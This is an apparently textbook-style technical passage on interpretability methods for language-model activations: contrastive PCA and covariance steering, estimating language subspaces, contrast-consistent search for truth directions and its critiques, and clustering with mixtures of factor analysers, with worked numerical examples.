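Severson and colleagues instead use a statistical model of how the two sets arise. A background activation is y = Sz + μ_y + noise, and a target activation is x = Sz + Wt + μ_x + noise. The columns of S span the variation that both sets share, and the columns of W span the extra variation in the target. The vectors z and t are each activation's coordinates in these subspaces. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the covariances are SSᵀ + σ²I for the background and SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I for the target.

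This model has no γ, but researchers must choose how many columns S and W have. It reduces to a probabilistic form of PCA on both sets together if W has no columns, and on the target set alone if S has none. It also assumes that the shared part varies by the same amount in both sets, which would be false if the sets contained topics in different proportions. Its main advantage is that it can be adapted to handle missing values and outliers. Activations have no missing values, but the massive activations of a few tokens are extreme outliers, so the version that handles outliers could be useful.

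### Contrastive covariance steering

Difference in means uses only the shift between sets, and contrastive PCA uses only the spread within them. Xenos and colleagues combine the two in *contrastive covariance steering*. The method starts with several classes of text, each about a different concept. One class is the target, and the method uses the others to identify which variation to ignore.

The first step computes the mean activation μ_c of each class c and averages these means into a *grand mean* μ_G. The target's displacement is δ = μ_target − μ_G. Plain difference in means compares the target with a single reference class, so any peculiarity of that class affects the resulting direction. Averaging over many classes reduces this effect.

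The second step measures the scatter of each class around the grand mean:

S_c = average of (x − μ_G)(x − μ_G)ᵀ over the class = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ.

Here Σ_c is the covariance within the class and δ_c is the displacement of the class from the grand mean. A class can therefore have large scatter along a direction either because its texts vary along it or because the whole class lies far out along it. The method then looks for k orthonormal directions, the columns of a matrix W, that maximise the trace of WᵀAW, where

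A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other classes).

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is the total contrastive scatter along the k directions. The solution is the top k eigenvectors of A, so no training is necessary. This is contrastive PCA with r in place of γ, except that the centring is different and there are several backgrounds. Finally, projecting the displacement δ onto the subspace gives the steering vector v = WWᵀδ.

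In the cooking and law example, suppose there are nine other classes, all at 0 on the politeness axis and split evenly between the two topics. The displacement of the polite class is 2.16 along topic and 1.8 along politeness. Its cosine similarity with politeness is still 0.64, so grand-mean centring alone hasn't helped. But the scatter along topic is 7.9 for the polite class and 9.1 for the others, while the scatter along politeness is 3.24 for the polite class and 0.04 for the others. With k = 1, the projected vector's cosine similarity with politeness rises to 0.86 when r = 1 and exceeds 0.999 when r = 10.

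The projection works here because the other classes vary in topic. If a confound occurs only in the target class, the objective rewards it as part of the concept. For example, if all the polite texts came from one website with unusual formatting, the projection would preserve the formatting.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method by deliberately introducing a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards many concepts, and grouped its instructions into five topics. They built one training set with natural topic proportions and another of the same size with about 90% of its examples from one topic. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, steering with the unprojected displacement scored 0.565 on the balanced set and 46% lower, 0.306, on the skewed set, where the displacement's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849. The projection reduced that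 similarity to 0.071 and raised the score on the skewed set to 0.543, 12% below the projected method's score on the balanced set. An oracle that used topic labels to delete the topic direction scored 0.583, so the projection closed about 86% of the gap between the unprojected vector and the oracle without using any topic labels.

It did need concept labels, because someone had to sort the texts into classes by concept. One other class is also not enough to get the full benefit. Scores were markedly higher with 5 to 10 other concepts added than with a single concept-free class alone. They peaked at 20 concepts and fell again at 50. Using only two classes may work less well partly because the grand mean then lies halfway between them. Both classes have the same squared displacement, which cancels completely at r = 1, so only the spread within each class determines the subspace.

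The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four benchmarks: AxBench, personality traits, basic emotions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are both true and informative. Contrastive covariance steering beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead was largest on AxBench, where it scored 0.28 to 0.32 points above the next-best steering method and 0.36 to 0.47 above the difference in means. Projection improved the plain difference in means by 0.28 to 0.36 points and the grand-mean version by 0.17 to 0.19, so most of the gain over the difference in means came from the projection.

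Prompting worked better than contrastive covariance steering on AxBench. A short instruction to focus on the concept scored between 0.97 and 1.05 on the three models, while steering scored 0.78 on Llama and 0.84 on Gemma. Steering did better on the other three benchmarks and in a test of 20-turn conversations, though that test covered only five concepts on one model. In that test, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with steering and from 91% to 71% with prompting.

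A language model judged most of these outputs, but 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order on a sample of 296 responses. A bigger concern is that Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r separately for each concept by scoring generated text, and the chosen r ranged from 0 to 300. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the two exceptions were both on personality traits. However, its AxBench scores dropped by 0.14 to 0.19 points. The best results therefore also depend on judgements of the model's output for each concept, which are a further kind of supervision.

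The directions from contrastive covariance steering also look closer to the intended concept. The last step of the model turns activations into word scores, so applying it to a direction gives a rough idea of which words' scores the direction raises. For a concept about dates in computer code in Qwen3-8B, the difference in means raised the scores of "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while contrastive covariance steering raised those of fragments of date-handling code, such as "datetime" and "strftime".

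### How much the estimator matters

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding the subspace for language in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs are the same mathematics problems in eleven languages, so the content stays fixed while the language changes. The first method averages the activations for each language and finds the main directions that separate the eleven averages. It can return at most ten directions, because the differences between eleven points span at most ten dimensions. The second method, a form of PCA on paired differences, averages the activations for each problem across its eleven versions and subtracts that average from each version. It then rescales the differences to equal length and runs PCA on them. This method can return more than ten directions, and it keeps variation that is specific to individual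 problems.

To compare the results, Punglia and colleagues took the difference v between two translations of a problem and computed the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace, ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖². On problems from a different collection, at the middle layers where the ten-dimensional subspaces did worst, the first estimator captured 24.0 to 44.8% of translation differences and the second captured 29.6 to 46.2%. Identical subspaces would capture identical shares, so the two estimators did not recover the same subspace. Their shares did rise and fall together across the layers, as the researchers stress. But similar shares don't imply similar subspaces, because two subspaces can each capture 30% of the same vectors' squared length without sharing a direction.

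Plain PCA, which uses no language labels, captured 26.5% in one model and 34.6% in another, slightly more than the first estimator's 24.0% and 32.8%. Much of the apparent language structure therefore lies in directions where activations vary a lot anyway. The second estimator beat plain PCA in all four models.

Neither subspace contained all the information about language. After either one was removed, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language with over 99.7% accuracy. Adding directions increased coverage, but slowly. In Qwen2.5-7B, going from 10 directions to 100 raised the second estimator's share from 47.9% to 74.0% on held-out problems from the collection used for fitting.

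A larger edit wasn't necessarily more useful, either. In Qwen2.5-7B, Punglia and colleagues weakened the first estimator's ten-dimensional subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper layers. The share of problems solved rose from 62.80% to 65.75%, but the share of answers in the right language fell from 99.82% to 80.58%. A one-dimensional version, at twice the strength, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.62% to 64.22%. This small gain came from the best of 37 configurations, measured on the same problems used to choose among them.

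Estimators differ much more when they average over different things. For *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 324 short texts expressing 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic, in six forms, including English, French, Python code and mathematical notation. They averaged each concept's activations over the six forms and ran PCA on the 18 averages. They also averaged each form's activations over the concepts and ran PCA on the six averages. To see what each subspace captured, they correlated the distances between activations with whether two texts had the same concept or the same form.

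In the full activation space of five models, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.20 for concept and 0.43 to 0.53 for form. In the subspace built from the concept averages, it was 0.32 to 0.37 for concept and at most 0.12 for form. In the subspace built from the form averages, it was about 0.63 for form and almost exactly zero for concept. The activations were the same each time, so these differences came from the choice of what to average over. The method requires labels for both concept and form, and Yuan and Su describe it as supervised.

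They also used patching, replacing only the ten concept dimensions with their values from the same concept in another form. This preserved 90 to 96% of the model's top predictions, compared with 60 to 74% for ten dimensions from plain PCA. This result is weak evidence that the concept subspace matters, because replacing ten random dimensions preserved about 99%. The reported averages also lie above their 95% confidence intervals in all five models, which suggests an error in the analysis.

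Directly comparing the subspaces found by two estimators takes little computation. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are k orthonormal directions spanning each subspace, the sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂, divided by k, is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.002, so an overlap of 0.3 would be far above chance, although most of each subspace would still lie outside the other.

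## Finding a direction by logical consistency

The contrast methods need someone to sort texts by concept. Sorting statements by truth requires knowing which ones are true, but a truth direction would be most useful for statements that nobody has checked. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), searches for a direction in activation space that satisfies this rule.

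This method is meant to get correct answers from models whose outputs are wrong. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters miss. If the model's activations still represent the correct answer, a researcher could read it from them.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The method first turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but nobody has to label which one. The method then runs the model on both texts and takes the activation at the last token of each, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".

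The biggest difference between x⁺ and x⁻ is usually the answer word. A probe that detects "Yes" would always give opposite results for the two halves of a pair, so it would satisfy the rule despite being useless. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each one, and does the same for "No".

Suppose that along some direction "Yes" adds 5 and "No" subtracts 5, while a true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. A question with the answer yes then has x⁺ = 6 and x⁻ = −6, and a question with the answer no has x⁺ = 4 and x⁻ = −4. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the mean of x⁺ is 5 and the mean of x⁻ is −5. Subtracting these means leaves 1 and −1 for the first kind of question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the remaining values depend only on whether the statement is true.

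Next, CCS trains a probe p(x) = σ(θᵀx + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction of θ is the result of the search. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the two halves, the loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a total loss of 0.25, all from the confidence term, and one that always outputs 0 has a total loss of 1, all from the consistency term. Burns and colleagues averaged the loss over all pairs, minimised it from ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss, none of which requires labels.

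CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the example, and comparing the result with 0.5. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) points out that the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when θᵀ(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0. The answer therefore depends only on the difference within the pair, and b does not affect it.

They also advise against treating a CCS probe's outputs as probabilities. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. On one dataset, a CCS probe on the decoder was 97.8% accurate although its outputs clustered around 0.5. A probe on the encoder had much more extreme outputs but was only 52.3% accurate.

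### Deciding which end means "true"

Reversing the direction turns every p into 1 − p. If a pair's outputs sum to one, this swaps them and leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine which end of the direction means "true".

Burns and colleagues treated whichever end of the direction gave higher accuracy on the test set as the true end, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also described a way to identify the true end without labels. If two statements A and B fall at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false. The end where "A and B" falls is therefore the false end. This works only if the model also represents the truth of compound statements along the same direction. Checking a few statements with known answers is simpler and probably more reliable.

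Labels can also enter through other choices in the experiment. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both answers were equally common, which requires knowing the answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses CCS on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It reads activations from the layer where CCS performs best on that dataset, and finding that layer also requires known answers.

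### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS in 2022 on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and common sense. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent. These averages exclude T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations often contained a better direction than the one CCS found.

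The direction seemed to reflect more than the quirks of one dataset, since a probe trained only on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. In another test, the researchers put a list of absurd questions and answers before each question. UnifiedQA's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its encoder went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seems to be weak evidence that CCS can recover what a model represents even when its output is wrong. The list barely affected most of the models, and a list of correct answers had a similar effect to the absurd one. The absurd list also lowered the accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's decoder, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

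It's also unclear how much the consistency loss contributed. PCA on the within-pair differences ignores logical consistency and still averaged 70.1%. Fry and colleagues later compared several methods on five datasets and four sets of activations from three models. CCS averaged 71.1%, PCA on differences 73.1% and random directions 63.9%. Without a choice of sign, random directions would average 50%, because reversing a direction reverses every answer. Choosing the better sign for each direction therefore added about 14 percentage points, and CCS scored only about seven points higher than random directions with that choice.

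### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-no property of the question. Let h be 1 if the question has some arbitrary property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

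A second proof shows that any probe can be converted into one that predicts an arbitrary property with the same loss. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², because the original favours low outputs. For example, if a probe had to give the same output for every input, the original total loss would be lowest at 0.4, although there is no truth-related reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6.

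These proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Training may seem unlikely to find a probe that depends on the number of letters in the question, because that number is the same in both halves of a pair and CCS looks for something that differs between them.

But the fact that cats are mammals is also the same in both halves. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true because the answer word matches the fact, and CCS detects that match. If a model also represents whether the answer word "matches" some irrelevant part of the text, CCS can detect that instead. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains CCS's failures this way, citing evidence that models sometimes represent a combination of two features along a separate direction.

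Suppose half of the texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", and that along some direction the answer word moves the activation by 6 in the banana texts and by 4 in the shed texts. The banana pairs are then at 6 and −6 and the shed pairs at 4 and −4, the same numbers as in the example with truth. Subtracting the means leaves 1 and −1 for banana and −1 and 1 for shed. These values are perfectly consistent but have nothing to do with truth.

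### Planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with film reviews, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The task was to say whether a review was positive or negative. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for every label-free method they tried. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, mostly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". CCS gave different results from different random starts, and in many of the 50 runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

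A real dataset is unlikely to contain such an odd pattern, so the researchers also tried a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment, while logistic regression with labels still found the sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected, but showed the same result when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

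Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the answer word, without finding a representation of her beliefs.

In a third experiment, the prompt said that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, but it never stated her opinion on the text in question. On company texts, nearly half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answer, while PCA and k-means were mostly accurate. This result is less certain than the other two, because Laurito and colleagues tried to replicate it on three models and got high accuracy from ordinary CCS.

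### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues proposed removing distractors before training the probe. For each pair, they compute the average (x⁺ + x⁻)/2. Anything that has opposite values in the two halves cancels, so the average should contain no information about which half is true. It keeps what the halves share, including a final "Banana". They cluster these averages with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically, then subtract the "Yes" and "No" means separately within each cluster.

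In the banana example, the means are 6 and −6 in the banana cluster and 4 and −4 in the shed cluster, so subtracting them leaves zeros and removes the distractor. Information about truth remains because both answers occur among the questions in each cluster.

The table below gives accuracies in per cent for the model Mistral-7B. The last two rows use CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, without a planted distractor. The "professor" prompt attributes the answers to a Professor Smith, who has instructions to read each claim literally and avoid common myths.

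| Test | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | PCA on differences | PCA with cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation clearly helps with random words. The result for Alice is harder to interpret, because only a few of the original CCS probes on Mistral-7B had predicted her opinion. Most were just inaccurate, so the method must have done something other than stop them from predicting her opinion.

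Clustering doesn't help with the effect of the prompt, where there are no separate groups to remove. It also can't remove a distractor that has opposite values in the two halves of each pair, because that distractor cancels in the average, as truth does. For example, if the true answers also tend to be more pleasant, clustering can't detect the difference in pleasantness.

### Consistency relative to variance

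In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) investigated what each part of the CCS loss does, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence loss, which is meant to rule out an uninformative answer, mattered more than the consistency loss, which is meant to express the logic of truth. The confidence loss alone gave average accuracies of 81 to 100%, while the consistency loss alone gave 60 to 70%.

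The confidence loss appears to do more than rule out the empty answer, because other ways of ruling it out worked less well. Schouten and Bloem used the consistency loss alone and either fixed the length of θ at 1, removed the directions in which the data had no variance, or did both. Accuracy stayed between 58 and 77%.

One proposed explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve in directions where activations hardly vary. The consistency loss is zero when θᵀx⁺ and θᵀx⁻ are equal and opposite. In a low-variance direction, both numbers are close to 0, so they sum to nearly 0 whatever the texts contain. The confidence loss rewards large values, and for a θ of fixed length, large values occur in directions with high variance. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, directions trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component.

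This pull helps when the intended feature varies a lot, as it often does at the answer word. It does harm when something else varies more. Schouten and Bloem therefore want the sum to be small *relative to* the variance along the direction. Consider three directions, with typical values for one pair:

| Direction | x⁺ | x⁻ | Squared sum | Squared difference | Sum of squares | Squared difference minus sum of squares |
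|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | −1.8 | 0.04 | 14.44 | 7.24 | 7.2 |
| High variance | 5 | 0.5 | 30.25 | 20.25 | 25.25 | −5 |
| Nearly empty | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Minimising the squared sum selects the nearly empty direction. Maximising the squared difference, which is PCA on differences, selects the high-variance direction, even though both of its values have the same sign. The truth direction ranks first only in the last column.

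To apply this to a whole dataset, let the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ be the centred activations for the two halves. The differences are D = X⁺ − X⁻, and X contains all the rows of both halves. The method takes the top eigenvectors of

DᵀD − XᵀX = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺).

For a unit direction u, this matrix gives −2 times the sum of (uᵀx⁺)(uᵀx⁻) over all pairs. The result is large when the two halves of the pairs lie far from zero on opposite sides along u. Using the sums C = X⁺ + X⁻ instead of the differences reverses the sign of the matrix, which gives the same directions in the opposite order. The formula resembles contrastive PCA, with the differences as the target and the individual activations as the background.

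Fry and colleagues had already proposed a loss that trades off the sums against the differences. The directions found with this loss had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those found by CCS, compared with 0.78 between CCS runs from different random starts. But the loss needs a weight for the trade-off, and they used labels to choose that weight. The eigenproblem has no such weight and no random start.

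Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing by the sum of squares instead of subtracting it. In the three-direction example, the ratio is 1.99 for truth and 2 for the nearly empty direction, so this version can favor noise, as the ratio versions of contrastive PCA can.

### How the closed-form solutions compare

Across 30 random starts, CCS at the answer token had an average accuracy of 87% on IMDB with almost no spread, 71 ± 14% on SNLI and 54 ± 6% on RTE. The task in both SNLI and RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares the range of CCS's percentage accuracy with the accuracy of methods that need no random start. The task in COPA is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and Cities contains statements about which country a city is in.

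| Dataset and token | CCS, lowest | CCS, median | CCS, highest | PCA on differences | Eigenproblem, subtraction | Eigenproblem, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, answer | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Cities, full stop after the answer | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |

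The eigenproblem matches CCS where CCS is reliable, and falls within the range of CCS results where CCS is unreliable. It gives the same result every time, but on SNLI that result is slightly worse than the median CCS run. Small differences shouldn't be given much weight, because the paper's two sets of CCS figures are not quite consistent. For one dataset, the average in one set is below the minimum in the other.

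The Cities row shows the purpose of the subtraction. PCA on differences was at chance on the full stop because its first component was a high-variance direction unrelated to truth. Its second component was 97% accurate, but identifying it as the right one would have required labels.

### Checking whether the pairs isolate one feature

Each direction's eigenvalue measures how strongly the two members of each pair oppose each other along it, taken over all pairs. If the members differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on SNLI and, in general, on the datasets where CCS's result depended on its random start. An unstable probe may therefore reflect a problem with the pairs, which more training runs wouldn't fix.

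On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. To interpret the first direction, Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values. In one, a host served dinner, and the choices for what happened next were "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry". In this and many other examples, the unpleasant choice was at one end and the pleasant one at the other, so the direction apparently tracked sentiment. The second direction identified the correct choice with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

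This diagnosis is useful, and computing the eigenvalues requires no labels. But the eigenvalues indicate only how many features differ within the pairs. A person had to read examples to work out that the first direction was sentiment, and confirming that the second was truth required labels.

### Truth and polarity

The same approach can look for several features on purpose. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues reported that models represent truth and polarity (whether a sentence contains a negation) in a shared subspace. Schouten and Bloem replicated this on Llama-2-7b with four versions of each statement about a city:

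| Statement | True? | Negated? | Is the claim without "not" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | Yes | No |

They stacked the differences for all six pairs and solved one eigenproblem. On held-out cities, the first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated negated statements from the rest. These are the only three ways to split four statements into two equal groups, so the method found a separate direction for every such split.

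The table also explains why pairing a statement with its negation works. The claim without "not" is the same in both halves, so it cancels in the difference. Polarity changes the same way in every pair, so subtracting the separate means removes it. Only truth remains, because the way it changes varies from pair to pair. In a dataset without negations, the first and last columns of answers are identical, so a direction that fits one also fits the other.

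### What a consistency condition can single out

Consistency can narrow the search to features that take opposite values in the two halves of a pair. Schouten and Bloem see it partly as an advantage that this constraint isn't specific to truth, because it is then useful for any property with a clear opposite. Prominence in the activations mainly determines which of the remaining features CCS finds.

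A prompt can make the truth of statements more prominent in the activations without making it more accessible to a classifier trained with labels. On CommonClaim, logistic regression with labels scored 81% with both prompts, but the professor prompt raised the accuracy of PCA on differences from 66% to 79%. Farquhar and colleagues found a more extreme gap between methods with and without labels in T5-11B, where every label-free method scored at chance on a topic-classification task that logistic regression could solve.

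More rules of logic might help. We could also require a probe to give the same answer to paraphrases, or to treat "A and B" as true only when both parts are. This would probably exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a character who is consistently wrong, since those can obey every rule of logic.

How much this matters depends on how many such sets of beliefs a model represents. Burns argued in 2022 that there would be few, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Neither side has counted them. Researchers would need outside information to choose even from a short list, and any statements with known answers would have to be ones on which the candidates disagree. For example, a review that Alice judges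 correctly can't help researchers distinguish her opinion from the truth.

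## Clustering activations into regions with their own subspaces

Clustering groups activations that lie close together, and researchers name the groups afterwards. Unlike contrast-consistent search, it doesn't need pairs of texts built around a chosen property. The result depends on how the method measures closeness, and therefore on the cluster shape it assumes.

### Plain clustering

In *k-means*, the researcher chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, often at randomly chosen activations. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between activations and their centres, though different starting points can lead to different clusters.

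K-means uses only the distance to the centre, so it works best when clusters are round and about equally wide. Suppose politeness takes only the values 2 and −2, while topic varies along a bell curve with variance 9. The activations form two long parallel stripes, one polite and one rude. Separating the stripes leaves an average squared distance of 9 from the centres. Cutting both stripes in half at the middle of the topic axis leaves only about 7.3, so k-means with k = 2 splits the activations by topic instead of politeness.

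The squared distance keeps falling as k rises, so it can't determine k by itself. It is common to plot the distance against k and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used an elbow curve to choose 1,000 clusters for the activations of single tokens and 50 for activations that summarise a whole input. Often there is no single right number. *MEME* (2020), which explains recurrent networks, notes that concepts become finer as the number of clusters increases.

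*Hierarchical clustering* postpones this choice. It starts with every activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, producing a tree that researchers can cut at any height. The clusters' shapes depend on how the distance between clusters is measured. Using the two nearest members allows long chains, while merging whichever pair adds least to the squared distance within clusters favours round clusters. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues applied hierarchical clustering to BERT's activations, called the resulting groups latent concepts, and had people label them. The standard algorithm is impractical for very large samples because it compares every pair of activations, and 100 million activations would form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

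*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) applies hierarchical clustering to a smaller problem, sorting the image patches that strongly activate one neuron into distinct patterns. It picks the number of clusters with the silhouette score. If a is an activation's average distance to the others in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. With a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. A high average score means the clusters are compact and well separated, so this method also tends to favour round clusters.

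Density-based clustering groups activations that lie in crowded areas separated by sparse ones. The clusters can have irregular shapes, and isolated activations can be left out of every cluster. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) used this method on image networks and concluded that perfect clusters are unobtainable because the data and the algorithm are both imperfect. It recommends using the clusters as a starting point for a person to explore.

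Graph methods link each activation to its nearest neighbours and look for communities, which are groups with many links inside and few leading out. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measures how separate a group is by its *conductance*, roughly the number of links leaving the group divided by the total number of link ends its members have. If the members have 1,000 link ends and 50 links lead outside, the conductance is 0.05. The paper finds groups with low conductance using a form of PageRank, which ranks activations by how often a random walk from a chosen starting activation visits them. A community can be long or curved, because its members only need to connect through a chain of neighbours. The number of communities depends on how many neighbours each activation has and how low the conductance must be, though nobody sets it directly.

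### The mixture of factor analysers

Plain clustering returns groups of activations but no subspaces. A mixture of factor analysers adds a subspace to each group. It assumes that every activation in region k arises as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise,

where μ_k is the centre and W_k is a matrix with a few columns, one for each dimension of the subspace. The vector z contains the activation's position within the region, as independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is independent in each coordinate, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share. The covariance of region k is therefore W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, which can be large in the directions that W_k spans and small elsewhere.

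This lets the mixture separate the two stripes. One region is centred at 2 on the politeness axis and the other at −2. In each region, W_k has a single column, which has length 3 and points along the topic axis. Each region therefore has a variance of 9 plus the noise variance along topic, but only the noise variance along politeness.

The low-dimensional form keeps the model small. With ten columns in a 4,096-dimensional space, a region's centre and subspace take about 45,000 numbers, while an unrestricted covariance matrix would take about 8.4 million.

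Each region also has a weight, π_k, which is the share of all activations that it should contain. To assign an activation, the model multiplies each region's weight by its density at that point and divides by the total over all regions. Suppose that in one dimension a narrow region has centre 0 and standard deviation 1, a wide region has centre 4 and standard deviation 3, and the weights are equal. The point 2 is equally far from both centres, so it is a tie for k-means. Leaving out a constant that cancels, the densities are

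- narrow: e^(−2²/2) = 0.135
- wide: (1/3)e^(−(2/3)²/2) = 0.267

The wide region therefore gets 0.267/(0.135 + 0.267), or 66%. At −4, the wide region gets 97%, even though its centre is twice as far away as the narrow one's, because the point is four standard deviations from the narrow centre but only 2.7 from the wide one. With thousands of coordinates, small differences in density multiply, so one region usually gets almost the whole share.

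### Training, and what the columns mean

Shafran and colleagues place the initial centres with k-means, give all regions equal weight, fill each W_k with random numbers and set every noise variance to 1. They then use gradient descent to maximise the likelihood, the density that the model assigns to the activations in the training sample. For one activation, the loss is

−log Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ),

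where N is the density of a Gaussian with the given centre and covariance. The centres, subspaces, weights and noise all change together, so the final regions can differ from the k-means clusters.

Initialising the centres with random noise often led to poor solutions. Starting from randomly chosen activations took about as many training steps as starting from k-means centres (26,136 against 28,008) and avoided running k-means first, but the final fit was worse.

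Training determines the subspace that the columns of W_k span, but not the individual columns, because rotating them leaves W_kW_kᵀ and therefore the likelihood unchanged. For example, the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) give variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes, and so do the columns (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), each of which mixes the axes. Researchers can choose the directions of greatest variance within the region, but this is a convention with the same weakness as PCA.

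After training, an activation decomposes into its region's centre and an offset within the region. The model estimates the coordinates as

ẑ = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k).

This shrinks the offset to allow for noise. In one dimension, with W_k = 3, noise variance 1 and an activation 5 away from the centre, ẑ is 15/10 = 1.5, and the reconstructed offset is 4.5 instead of 5.

### What the regions contain

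Shafran and colleagues fitted these mixtures to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One broad region in Llama covered film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promoted words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy". Moving it along a single column of W_k promoted a narrower group, such as television words or spy and detective words. A narrow region centred on the token "National". Its columns separated contexts such as sports leagues from government committees, so a region that looks trivial from its centre can still vary in meaningful ways.

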